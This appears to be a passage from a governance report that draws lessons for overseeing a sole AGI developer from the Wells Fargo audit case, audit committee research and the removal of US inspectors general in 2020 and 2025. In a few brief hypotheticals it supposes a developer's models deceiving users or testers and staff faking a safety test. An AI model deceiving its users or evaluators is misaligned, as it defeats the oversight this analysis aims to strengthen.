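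An AGI developer's auditors could easily make the same mistake. They might confirm that staff investigate each case in which a model deceives its users and that engineers correct each one, and rate the process effective. But the number of cases could be rising because of how the developer trains its models, which nobody had asked the auditors to examine.

The information that did reach the committee was easy to miss. Before 2014, the audit department's quarterly reports were 50 to 150 pages long. Most mentioned allegations about sales practices, alongside embezzlement, loan fraud and falsified records. The pages of highlights that the committee began to receive in 2013 did not mention the sales practice allegations.

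Julian disputes nearly all of this. He argued to the OCC that he had told the board what he knew, and that there was no point in repeating what others had already told it. He also argued that his department had monitored the retail bank, and that monitoring was sensible while the bank was changing its controls. The OCC replied that monitoring did not test whether the controls worked, and that a problem that lasted nearly four years plainly needed more warnings.

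The OCC's first point seems right. The second is less convincing, because the board did have some warning. The bank's risk managers listed sales practices as a significant risk in reports to the board from early 2014, and a newspaper had already described the practices. The directors say management never told them how large the problem was. That may well be true, but the claim comes from the directors' own report, and they had an obvious interest in its conclusions.

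Julian also says the OCC was protecting itself. The agency admitted in 2017 that it had found problems with the bank's sales practices but failed to act on them effectively or in time. In May 2015 one of its own examiners had written in an email that management was the real problem, and that the agency was trying to "pin the tail" on the "wrong donkey" by concentrating on the auditors. These details come from American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, an interview in which Julian complains that the judge, whom the OCC employed, would not admit evidence about what the agency had known. The OCC told the newspaper that its case was "warranted and fully supported." The examiner's email is a good argument that others deserved more of the blame, but it does little to show that the audits were adequate, particularly since the agency's formal letter a month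 later found them inadequate.

The case ended without a clear winner. The OCC first sought a $2 million penalty from Julian, then raised it to $7 million, which it imposed in January 2025. Julian appealed to a federal court, but in April the two sides settled for $100,000 and a personal cease-and-desist order, which ended the appeal (OCC, 2025). McLinko, who had faced a $1.5 million penalty, paid $50,000. The OCC had also imposed a $10 million penalty on the retail bank's former risk officer, but it later settled that case for nothing, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

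So no federal court has ruled on whether Julian did his job. He takes the small penalty as proof that the OCC never had a case, but he also says he would probably have won on a technicality. If so, the settlement is weak evidence of how well he audited.

A fine for burying a finding can deter an auditor only if the auditor expects to pay it. In this case the regulator took five years to go from charges to a final decision, then accepted 1.4% of the fine. The bank's insurance covered Julian's legal bills, and he says he would otherwise have had to settle. An auditor deciding in 2015 whether to report bad news would have had little reason to fear such a penalty.

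Julian spent about a year on paid leave while regulators reviewed the scandal. Charlie Scharf then became chief executive in October 2019 and, by Julian's account, decided that Julian should retire. The audit committee may have approved the decision, and there were respectable reasons for it. But if Julian is right, it was the chief auditor's administrative boss who decided that he should leave.

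Nothing here suggests that management threatened Julian or kept him from the committee. He met its members regularly and could have told them anything. If the OCC is right, he had a good reporting line and did not use it, but if he is right, the board already knew enough to act and the failure was the board's.

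## Audit committees and whether they check management

An auditor who reports to the audit committee depends on part-time directors who may be friends of the chief executive and who learn about the company mostly from papers its managers wrote. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress tried to make it harder for management to influence these directors. Much of the extensive research on such rules has discouraging findings.

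### What Congress changed after Enron

The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt after their accounts turned out to be fraudulent. In July 2002, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, section 301 of which covers the audit committees of publicly listed companies.

Under section 301, every member of the committee must be independent of the company. The committee directly oversees the external auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks the published accounts, and it hires the firm, sets its pay and receives its reports. It can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers with company money, and it must set up a way for people to complain about accounting and auditing, anonymously if they wish. FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers* summarizes these powers. In April 2003 the Securities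 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the exchanges not to list any company that does not comply, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers*.

In December 1999 the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ had already told most listed companies to have at least three audit committee members, all independent. A board could appoint one member who wasn't independent if it thought the company really needed that person. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?*, found that about 2% of the companies they studied did so, including Apple and Costco. Even Enron had eleven independent directors on a board of fourteen, as Tung notes in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (2011).

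Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee to choose the outside accountants, but it does not mention the head of internal audit. The committee may therefore leave management to hire, pay and dismiss that person. Where a board does control the post, it is usually following professional standards or the company's own rules. Section 201 protects the external auditor's independence but does little for the internal auditor's. It bars the external audit firm from also doing a client's internal audits. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) attributes this ban to a concern that large fees for extra services might tempt the firm to go easy on the accounts.

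The Act would also fit an AGI developer badly. Its complaints channel is for accounting and auditing, so it might not cover an engineer's complaint that a colleague had faked a safety test. Only listed companies have to comply. A government project or an international consortium would have no shares to list, and a company with enough private money could choose not to list.

### Independent in law and independent in substance

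Under section 301, a director is legally independent if she takes no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company apart from her pay as a director, and is not an "affiliated person" of the company or a subsidiary. The idea is that she gains little from inflated profits, whereas an executive with a bonus may gain a lot. She is independent in substance if she would go against the chief executive when the evidence called for it. Regulators write rules about money and family rather than about this willingness, so being friends with the chief executive does not disqualify a director.

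In 2003 a Delaware judge, Leo Strine, refused to accept that two directors of Oracle, the software company, were impartial, though Tung points out that they could still have counted as independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. Oracle had asked the two, both Stanford professors, to decide what should happen to a lawsuit against other directors. One defendant was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two. A second had directed millions of dollars in donations to Stanford. A third was Oracle's chief executive, who had also given Stanford millions and was thinking of giving more.

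The economists Hwang and Kim tried to measure social ties between directors and chief executives at America's hundred largest companies from 1996 to 2005. According to Tung, they checked whether each director shared a university (attended at about the same time), military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. They called a director who shared two or more of these "socially dependent". Boards with a legally independent majority paid their chief executives about as much as other boards did. Where a majority of directors were both legally and socially independent, the chief executive received $3.3 million less, against an average of $12.8 million.

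The study also covered audit committees whose members were all legally independent. The chief executive's bonus, which averaged $2.6 million, was about $730,000 higher if even one member was socially dependent. This is a little worrying because bonuses often depend on reported profits, which the audit committee is supposed to check, but it does not prove that anybody tampered with the profits.

The same test would disqualify most of the people an AGI developer's audit committee needs, because two of its five items are academic discipline and industry. If the chief executive is a computer scientist who has spent a career in AI, any director with the same background counts as socially dependent, even if the two share no friends or university. Tung doubts that a rule could list all the ties that matter without also catching many harmless ones.

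### Do independent committees produce better accounts?

Companies have some freedom over when to record income. A company that ships $10 million of goods in December and gets paid in February normally counts the sale in December, so its profit for the year exceeds the cash it took in. Accountants call such differences accruals, and most are legitimate. Researchers use a company's sales growth, buildings and equipment, and industry figures to estimate how large its accruals should be. They treat accruals above or below that estimate as a sign that managers have manipulated the results.

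In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, Klein (2002) applied this method to large US companies. She found that companies whose audit committees were more independent had smaller unexplained accruals, and that the effect was strongest where independent directors were in the minority. The working paper, Klein (2000), used 687 observations of S&P 500 companies from 1992 and 1993, and found no difference between companies with wholly independent committees and the rest. The benefit seemed to come from having a majority of independent directors, with no further gain from replacing the last insider or two.

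Even the result about majorities is rather fragile. About 87% of the committees had an independent majority, so the result depends on the other 90 or so. In the simplest version of the test, it disappeared when Klein set the cutoff at 40% or 60% instead of 50%. She also found less manipulation where the committee included an outside shareholder with at least 5% of the company. That makes sense, since such a shareholder has a lot of money at stake, but only about a dozen companies had one on the committee.

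Romano reviewed sixteen studies that bear on whether a fully independent audit committee is better than a partly independent one. Ten found no benefit, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, but Romano considers three of those five too flawed to rely on. The remaining two are weak grounds for a law, because under the usual statistical standards, when no effect exists, about one study in twenty will still find one.

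The count is hard to dispute and agrees with Klein's working paper, although Romano wanted Congress to make these rules optional and the word "quack" in her title is loaded. Romano also reports that, in a few studies, having a financial expert on the committee improved the accounts more than full independence did. Congress had made independence compulsory but only required companies to disclose whether they had an expert and, if not, why not.

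Kim and Klein later tested the 1999 rule on 1,122 companies, 59% of which would have to change because they did not already have an audit committee of at least three members, all independent. Those companies' shares did not rise relative to the others' as the rule moved from a speech in September 1998 to approval in December 1999, which suggests that investors did not expect the change to help. This was true even of companies with a record of correcting or manipulating their earnings, which had the most to gain. The quality of the accounts did not improve afterwards either.

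This evidence gives some support for an AGI developer having an audit committee with mostly independent members and one or two experts who are too close to the company to count as independent. A listed US company could not legally have such a committee.

### When outsiders help and when they hurt

Companies normally choose their own directors, so a company that performs well with independent directors may have performed well before it appointed them. The new rules helped researchers with this problem because they forced some companies to add independent directors. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, compared how performance changed between 2000 and 2005 at those companies and at companies that already complied.

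On average, adding independent directors made no difference. But it helped companies that outsiders could easily learn about and harmed those they could not. The researchers judged this by how many stock analysts followed a company, how much the analysts disagreed, and how wrong their forecasts of its earnings were. Tung gives the size of the effects for a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

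| Companies | Return on assets | Market value relative to cost of assets | Annual stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the cheapest information | 1.3% higher | 8.1% higher | 3.8% higher |
| Quarter with the costliest information | 1.7% lower | 15.8% lower | 2.4% lower |

This is probably the best evidence that independent directors matter at all. But it concerns profits and share prices, and by those measures a director who stops a profitable fraud would look like a failure for a while. Tung also observes that directors can see much that analysts cannot, so a board may understand its own company even when analysts don't.

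An AGI developer's finances could be much easier to assess than its models' behavior. Analysts might forecast its revenue quite well, but a director who wants to know whether its newest model would deceive the people testing it needs skilled staff, access to the model and a lot of time. Reading more board papers will not make up for a lack of these.

Internal audit can supply some of this information, and the company partly controls how hard information is to get. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) reports that when a rule gave some companies more independent directors, the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew about those companies changed. An AGI developer's directors could pay for enough good auditors to learn what they need to know. They would then have to make it safe for the auditors to tell them, since experienced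 auditors see taking bad news to the committee as a risk to themselves.

### What happens at the meetings

All of these studies infer what a committee does from who sits on it. *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2009) instead draws on interviews with 42 audit committee members at US public companies about six areas of the committee's work. Many said they tried hard to monitor the accounts and avoided joining committees that existed for show. Yet in all six areas the researchers found some real checking and some ceremonial checking, where the committee went through the motions of oversight because people expect a respectable company to have it.

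Directors have reasons to make their work sound serious, so the ceremonial share may well be larger than the interviews suggest. Answers also differed between accounting experts and other members, and between those who joined before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. If two committees had identical rules and equally qualified members, an outsider could not tell which one was ceremonial.

New rules may even make oversight worse by using up directors' time. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* raises the possibility that independent directors who spend more hours in committees without managers have fewer chances to question them. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that where most independent directors sat on at least two of the board's three main committees, companies manipulated their earnings less and were readier to replace a chief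 executive who performed badly. They also found that the directors gave worse advice on strategy. An AGI developer should probably accept worse strategic advice from its directors in exchange for better oversight, because it can get strategic advice from many other people.

### Friends and powerful chief executives

In *The audit committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) examined social ties between audit committee members and chief executives at US-listed companies from 2004 to 2008, when the law already required every member to be independent. They separated friendship from professional acquaintance, which they called "advice networks". Professional ties did no apparent harm, but where members had friendship ties to the chief executive, the company bought less auditing and manipulated its earnings more. Its external auditors were also less likely to report weak internal controls or to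 warn that the company might not survive.

Almost 40% of the about 2,000 companies in the study had audit committees with social ties to the chief executive, and nearly half the members of those committees had such ties, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2014). *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk* surveyed 134 audit committee members, and those with personal ties to the chief executive reported doing less to assess the risk of fraud and the honesty of management.

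This is more encouraging for an AGI developer than Hwang and Kim's findings, because most AI experts who know the chief executive presumably know them through work. A developer could reasonably accept directors who have sat on research panels with the chief executive and reject those who go on holiday with them, though in a small field the same people may do both.

A chief executive can also influence the committee without having friends on it. Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) argue in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness in Substance Versus in Form* that a powerful chief executive can reduce or even cancel the benefit of independent and expert members, so that the committee only appears effective.

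*CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts to the audit committee* (Bedford and colleagues, 2023) suggests one way this happens. The study found that powerful chief executives influence which accounting experts join the committee, and that effective experts are less likely to chair it. Without effective experts, these chief executives were more likely to use their freedom over the accounts to narrowly meet analysts' forecasts. The experts did not seem to be avoiding such companies. US rules keep chief executives out of the formal nomination of directors, so the researchers think they use informal channels, including friendships with the directors who do the nominating.

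A director who joined during the chief executive's tenure may also feel grateful for the seat. The evidence Tung cites is that chief executives earn more when more of the outside directors arrived after they did, and when they have been at the company longer than the head of the committee that sets their pay. Gratitude might have a weaker effect on an audit committee, where a member who overlooks a fraud can end up in court. It would still be sensible to ask how many members joined under the present chief executive, which is usually all of them if the chief executive founded the company.

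### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers have found that companies with better audit committees tend to do better. Almaqoushi and Powell (2017) combined several characteristics of audit committees into an index of quality, using data from 2002 to 2012. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have weak internal controls and were worth more afterwards.

Well-run companies may choose good committees because they are well run, which would make the committees look more effective than they are. Companies in trouble may appoint independent directors to reassure investors, which would make independence look harmful. And if powerful chief executives keep effective experts away, honest accounts that seem to result from the experts may instead result from having a less powerful chief executive. Studies of rules that make companies change their committees largely avoid this problem, so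 those by Kim and Klein and by Duchin and colleagues deserve more weight than simple comparisons.

The measures are also weak, because researchers can't observe manipulation directly, and unusual accruals may reflect either dishonesty or just an unusual business. Klein estimated normal accruals for the same companies in two ways. The average error should have been about zero, but only one method produced that result. Studies of proven fraud avoid this problem, but they miss undetected frauds, including those that a bad committee helped to hide.

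Since 2002, researchers have also been unable to compare listed companies that have a fully independent committee with those that don't, because every listed company must have one. This is partly why they turned to studying friendship and expertise. Kim and Klein note that these newer findings apply only to directors who are already legally independent, so the findings give no reason to think that legal independence is useless.

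None of these methods is good at detecting whether independent committees prevent rare disasters. Suppose full independence saved one company in a thousand from complete collapse. That would raise the value of the average company by about 0.1%, far too little to show up against the ordinary noise in share prices. For an investor with a diversified portfolio, the benefit would be small. But if the disaster were the release of a dangerous AI system by the only company able to build one, preventing it could justify having a fully independent committee. The evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that independent committees improve ordinary accounting very much, but a weaker reason for an AGI developer to do without one.

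### When the founder controls the votes

Suppose the founder and chief executive of an AGI company owns 15% of its shares. Her shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, so she has about 64% of the votes. The company is listed, and its audit committee has three members, all legally independent.

Suppose the chief audit executive tells the audit committee that somebody altered a safety test result before the company released a model, and that the founder may have known. The committee hires a law firm to investigate. So far the process has worked as Congress intended. The founder cannot order the committee to stop, and she cannot join it, because the Act does not treat a director with 10% or more of the shares as independent (Kim and Klein).

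But she can replace its members. In most US companies, whoever holds a majority of the votes can elect the directors, and can often remove them without giving a reason. She votes out the three members and elects three others who take no fees from the company and have no other formal connection with it. The new committee is legally as independent as the old one and has all the powers that section 301 grants, so it can end the law firm's investigation, dismiss the external auditor and take charge of the anonymous complaints. If the company follows the usual standards for internal audit, its board can then authorize the removal of the chief audit executive. None of this would break section 301.

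Section 301 gives its powers to the committee, whoever its members are. This takes power away from the chief executive in a company with many small shareholders, but the founder of this company can get it back by replacing three members. The Act keeps large shareholders off the committee, even though Klein's few examples suggest that they make good members. It still lets a controlling shareholder choose all the committee's members.

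Doing this would have some bad consequences for the founder. Three directors leaving in the middle of an investigation would attract reporters, regulators and lawsuits from other shareholders. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in its shares would cost her $15 billion. This is a real deterrent at an ordinary company, but it would be weaker at a sole AGI developer, because investors who wanted a share in AGI could not buy it anywhere else and might decide to put up with her.

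She may never need to remove anyone, because the members know she can, and she will probably have chosen people who are unlikely to start such an investigation. But directors have less to lose than the auditor, because the seat is part-time and most of them have other income and established reputations. Some would resign publicly in protest, which could do more good than staying.

Many founders would want to know if their staff were faking safety tests, and a founder with secure control can protect an honest auditor from shareholders who care only about the next quarter. The committee may work well for years under such a founder, as long as its findings are about other people. To protect an auditor whose findings are about the founder, committee members would need to owe their seats to someone the founder cannot outvote.

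## The notice-and-reasons rule and the 2020 removals of inspectors general

Congress has always let the president dismiss the inspectors general of large agencies, but since 1978 it has required him to give his reasons. A notice-and-reasons rule like this allows dismissal for any reason, as long as whoever orders it notifies a named body and explains why.

A notice-and-reasons rule protects the auditor only indirectly. The current rule requires the president to write to both houses of Congress at least 30 days before an inspector general's dismissal takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020) describes the 30 days as time for Congress to use its legislative powers and other influence to talk the president out of the dismissal. For example, a committee can hold hearings, and a single senator can delay the president's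 nominees for other jobs. A president who expects enough opposition may keep an inspector general they would otherwise fire.

The notice-and-reasons rule works only if Congress learns the real reason for a removal while the inspector general is still at work. Some members of Congress, preferably from the president's own party, also have to care, since he will expect the other party to object to nearly anything.

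### From 1978 to the Walpin case

The House committee that drafted the 1978 law wanted the president to report his reasons for any removal. The Justice Department called this an improper restriction on the president's power over his appointees. The committee disagreed, but the House dropped the requirement and proposed that the head of GAO investigate each removal instead. The Senate then restored the duty to give reasons, and the House accepted it. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, traces this history and quotes the Senate committee's report. The senators did not require "cause", but they expected the president to have some justification other than the inspector general having embarrassed the executive. They left that expectation out of the statute, which also let the president send his reasons after the removal.

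On 20 January 1981, the day he took office, President Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general then serving. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020), the chair of the House Committee on Government Operations and its senior minority member both warned that this could politicize the post. Reagan renominated five of those he had removed, and Congress approved of his other choices. By April the chair, L. H. Fountain, said his concerns had eased, but he still thought the removals had done serious damage by making inspectors general look like political appointees who leave with each administration.

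Reagan's partial retreat probably had more to do with needing the Senate to confirm new inspectors general than with the rule requiring him to explain the removals.

The episode led to a custom of new presidents keeping the existing inspectors general, which every new president after Reagan followed until 2025. In 1988 and 1992, the two senior senators on the committee responsible for inspectors general wrote to the incoming president that they expected the current ones to stay.

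In 2008 Congress required the president to send his reasons at least 30 days before a removal. The Senate committee hoped this would allow a dialogue and deter improper dismissals, though it added that the president's ultimate authority had not changed. (The House had voted to limit the grounds for dismissal as well, but the Senate would not agree.)

President Obama was the first to use the new procedure. In June 2009 he told Congress that he was removing Gerald Walpin, inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program. He wrote only that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in Walpin, and he suspended him with pay at once. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had long championed inspectors general, held up a nominee to get more information. The White House sent senators a fuller account within five days, but Walpin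 never got his job back.

Walpin sued and lost. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the sentence about confidence met "the minimal statutory mandate". It also held that the law entitled Walpin to have his formal removal delayed until the 30 days ended, but not to keep working during that time. The trial judge had already pointed out that the notice was there so that Congress, not the inspector general, could act on it.

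The ruling was narrow because Walpin had asked for an order restoring him to office, which courts grant only when the legal duty is clear and indisputable. Judges might have read the statute more strictly in another kind of case. In practice, though, presidents now knew they could comply by writing one stock sentence and placing the inspector general on leave the same day.

### Five cases in six weeks

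Between 3 April and 15 May 2020, President Trump dismissed two inspectors general, replaced two acting ones and publicly attacked the work of a fifth official.

In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the Senate-confirmed inspector general of the intelligence community, judged a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, and told Congress that it existed. The complaint led to Trump's impeachment. On 3 April 2020 Trump wrote to the two congressional intelligence committees that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Atkinson. The next day he was more specific, telling reporters that Atkinson was "a total disgrace" who "took a fake report and he brought it to Congress", according to Axios' *Trump ousting intelligence community inspector general* (2020). Atkinson had finished his work on the complaint months earlier, so dismissing him could not stop that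 work, but it could punish him and warn other inspectors general.

Glenn Fine had been the Pentagon's acting inspector general for more than four years. In late March, his fellow inspectors general chose him to chair the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which Congress had just created to oversee $2 trillion in emergency spending. The law required the chair to be an existing inspector general, WRVO (2020) reported. On 6 April, Trump made Sean O'Donnell, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Pentagon's acting inspector general as well. Fine returned to his post as deputy, which made him ineligible for the committee, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Trump removes inspector general who was to oversee $2 trillion stimulus spending* (2020).

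Others were responsible for choosing the committee's chair, but Trump undid their choice by filling a different post. He gave no reason. Fine later resigned.

The same day, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services published a survey of more than 300 hospitals, which reported severe shortages of tests and protective equipment. Christi Grimm, a career official, had led the office since January as principal deputy. Trump asked reporters for the inspector general's name, wondered aloud whether politics had influenced the report, and later called it a "Fake Dossier" on Twitter. He did not dismiss Grimm, so he did not have to notify Congress, but other auditors almost certainly saw that a critical report could draw a public attack from the president.

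Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general since 2013, learned late on 15 May that Trump no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him too. Linick's office was then conducting two reviews involving Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. One concerned whether Pompeo and his wife had misused government resources. The other, which Democrats in Congress had requested, concerned the emergency declaration the administration had used in 2019 to push through $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Pompeo had declined an interview for the arms review but sent written answers.

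Linick told congressional investigators that Brian Bulatao, the under secretary for management, had "tried to bully" him (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Excerpts from Joint Transcribed Interview*, 2020). By his account, Bulatao and the department's acting legal adviser told him that the arms sales were a matter of policy and therefore none of his business. Linick replied that he was reviewing how officials had carried out the policy, not whether it was wise, and continued the review. On 7 May the House committee asked his office how it was going. Trump dismissed him eight days later, on Pompeo's recommendation.

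The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. Linick said that Bulatao had never told him to stop, and that nobody had complained to him about his requests for documents on Pompeo's use of resources. Still, the secretary of state's recommendation was enough to get the department's inspector general removed, even though the law gives the secretary no power to dismiss him.

Also on 15 May, Trump replaced Mitch Behm, the acting inspector general of the Department of Transportation, with Howard Elliott, who ran the department's pipeline safety agency. Elliott was now in charge of auditing the department, including the agency he still led. GAO would call this a self-review threat. House Democrats opened an investigation. The White House later praised Elliott's qualifications but did not explain what had been wrong with Behm.

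| Official | Agency | Status | What Trump did | Advance notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | Intelligence community | Confirmed by the Senate | Dismissed him | Yes |
| Fine | Defense | Acting | Replaced him as acting head | Not required |
| Grimm | Health and Human Services | Principal deputy | Attacked her office's report | Not applicable |
| Linick | State | Confirmed by the Senate | Dismissed him | Yes |
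| Behm | Transportation | Acting | Replaced him as acting head | Not required |

Counts of the 2020 removals differ because people count different things. Garvey counts two permanent and two acting inspectors general. A witness from the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that Trump had "removed four". CBS News counted five removed or replaced, presumably including Grimm.

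The distinction matters because the notice rule did not cover acting officials. A separate law on vacancies let the president replace them largely as he liked, so Fine, after four years in charge, had less protection than a newly confirmed inspector general. A president could therefore keep an audit office weak by never nominating anyone to lead it. In 2021, 13 of the offices with presidentially appointed heads had no confirmed inspector general, and four of them, including the CIA's and the Pentagon's, had gone without one for more than five years.

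### What the 30 days were worth

Trump immediately put both Atkinson and Linick on paid leave and installed acting replacements. Within a week of the notice about Atkinson, his office's website listed his successor. At the State Department, Trump chose Stephen Akard, who ran one of the department's offices and so ultimately reported to Pompeo. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *IG Independence and Empowerment Act* (2021) describes both dismissals as taking effect more or less at once. Congress still had its 30 days to object, but the president already had most of what he wanted. Linick could not finish his reviews during that month, and whoever was in charge of them owed the job to the president.

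On 8 April, five days after the Atkinson notice, a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Trump that lost confidence was not a sufficient reason for removal. Grassley wrote again after Linick's dismissal. The White House (2020) answered both letters on 26 May with a long defense of the president's constitutional powers, but gave no further reasons for the removals. It argued that Trump had used nearly the same words as Obama and the same kind of leave, and that the courts had upheld both, which was a good argument under the law at the time.

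The White House also said that Trump had given notice as an accommodation to Congress, and that presidents of both parties had long doubted whether Congress could require it. It cited the Justice Department's objection in 1977 and George H. W. Bush's 1989 statement on signing a bill with a similar rule. Bush had promised to explain any removal, but as a courtesy and not because the statute obliged him to. Notice given only as a courtesy is a weak protection, since a president can stop giving it.

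On 4 June Grassley blocked two of Trump's nominees, one for a senior State Department post and one to run the National Counterterrorism Center. Eight days later he received written reasons for both dismissals. They arrived two days before Linick's notice period ended and 40 days after Atkinson's had.

In *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley*, Grassley (2020) says the explanation he received for Atkinson's removal was a transcript of Trump telling reporters that Atkinson had done "a terrible job" and rushed the Ukraine complaint. Grassley noted that the law had given Atkinson only 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible. He did not think Trump's reasons justified the removal, but he accepted them as reasons and let the nominee go forward. A president can therefore comply with a notice-and-reasons rule by admitting to the motive its drafters hoped to discourage.

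Bulatao explained Linick's dismissal in a letter of 8 June, more than three weeks after the fact. The letter asked the inspectors general's council to investigate how Linick had handled a leak of information about one of his office's reports. Bulatao complained, among other things, that Linick had picked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into the leak and had refused to show the department's leaders the result. Linick told Congress that he had tried the council first and that it had sent him elsewhere. Grassley also had doubts, because inspectors general often investigate one another's offices, but he released the second nominee anyway.

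Grassley moved the White House by threatening its nominees. He knew from the notice when to use that threat, but a senator with nothing to withhold would have received the 26 May letter and little more. A notice rule at a sole AGI developer would therefore need a recipient that the developer depends on. If the developer needed a regulator's approval for its next training run, the regulator could delay the run until it received a proper answer. A board whose members all owe their seats to the founder would receive only a letter like the one of 26 May.

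Neither Atkinson nor Linick returned to his post. Their cases don't show that the rule was useless, because a removal reaches Congress only when deterrence has already failed. Garvey argues that the rarity of removals since 1978 suggests that the rule, together with other protections, discouraged presidents. That may be right, but the Congressional Research Service points out that some inspectors general may have resigned quietly under threat of dismissal. Those resignations would not be counted as removals, so the rule would look more effective than it was.

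### The 2022 amendments

Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill on the day he released the nominees. It took Congress until December 2022 to pass a reform, after a Senate committee removed a House provision that would have allowed dismissal only for listed causes. The committee's own account, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act* (2022), reads like a list of answers to what Trump had done in 2020. Each answer leaves him or his successors some room:

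| What happened in 2020 | The rule since 2022 | What a president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One stock sentence as the reason | A "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" | Dismiss for a bad reason, stated in detail |
| Paid leave from the first day | No leave during the 30 days unless the president finds that the inspector general poses a threat | Make that finding |
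| Acting heads from the audited department | The office's own deputy, or someone with recent service in an inspector general's office | Pick a more agreeable official from another inspector general's office |
| Acting heads replaced without notice | 30 days' notice, with reasons | Replace them on the thirty-first day |

The exception for threats is wide. It sensibly covers an inspector general who might hurt someone, destroy evidence or damage government property. It also covers one who might otherwise jeopardize "legitimate government interests", which a president could say of almost any auditor with an embarrassing report.

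The limits on acting heads are probably the most useful change. They would have ruled out Akard and Elliott, who came from the management of the departments they were to audit. They would not reliably have saved Fine's chairmanship, because a president could still replace an acting inspector general like him with an experienced official from another office. The pandemic committee would then lose its chair in the same way, but a month later.

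Two other provisions apply after a removal. Within 15 days, the acting head must report to Congress on the work that was under way when the inspector general left, which makes it harder to drop an investigation unnoticed. If the president has not nominated a replacement 210 days after a post falls vacant, he must tell Congress why and give a target date for a nomination, though he does not have to meet it.

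### The first uses

In March 2024 President Biden told Congress that he was removing Martin Dickman, inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railroad workers. Biden's letter used the old phrase about "fullest confidence", but this time the White House also sent supporting information. The Integrity Committee, which investigates inspectors general, had found "credible evidence" that Dickman had abused his staff and tried to impede its investigation.

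Biden also found that Dickman's presence threatened legitimate government interests and put him on leave immediately. So the first inspector general dismissed under the new law stopped work on the day of the notice, as Atkinson and Linick had. The exception fits this case fairly well, since someone accused of obstructing an inquiry into his own office should not be running that office. But the inquiry was still open, and Grassley complained that Biden had not given enough detail about the dismissal or the leave.

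Biden used the new procedure again in May, waiting the full 30 days before replacing the acting inspector general of the Commerce Department with an official from the Interior Department's inspector general's office. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) notes that the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House science committee had asked him to make the change after investigating alleged retaliation against whistleblowers.

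These cases were easy tests of the stronger rule because people outside the White House had gathered the evidence in both, and Congress had requested the change in the Commerce case. Neither shows whether the rule could restrain a president who objected to an auditor's findings. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress.

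## The 2025 dismissals of inspectors general and what the courts did

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, four days after President Trump returned to office, the White House personnel office fired inspectors general across the government in a two-sentence email. One of them, Mark Greenblatt of the Interior Department, phoned Mike Ware, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration and chair of the inspectors general's council, to tell him. Ware said he had been fired too, Greenblatt recalls in E&E News' *Interior's fired IG warns against hiring of a 'lackey' watchdog*.

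Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's inspector general for 22 years, received an email saying that "due to changing priorities" her position was "terminated, effective immediately". *Storch v. Hegseth* (2025), the complaint that Fong, Ware and six others filed in February, quotes the email. Trump had given Congress no notice, although the law required 30 days' notice. "Changing priorities" was also much less specific than the detailed, case-specific reasons that Congress had required since 2022.

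Ware replied to the personnel director the same night and recommended talking to the White House's lawyers, because the dismissals did not seem "legally sufficient" (Ware, 2025). The White House heard about the problem within hours, when it could still easily have withdrawn the emails and sent Congress a proper notice.

Speaking to reporters on Air Force One the next day, Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do", Stars and Stripes (2025) reported, though no new president had done anything similar since Reagan in 1981. He said he did not know the people he had dismissed, many of whom he had appointed, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs. He also said "They're not my people," according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

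The Washington Times (2025) reported that Ware told MSNBC the official reason for the dismissals was "the most alarming part" because inspectors general do not belong to any administration. An auditor who must share management's priorities to keep the job cannot freely report that those priorities are failing.

### Locked out

Fong believed that the email dismissing her had no legal effect, so on Monday she went to the office as usual and held several meetings. Then Agriculture Department employees cut off her computer access, took her computer and phone, and deactivated her badge. She packed her belongings and left.

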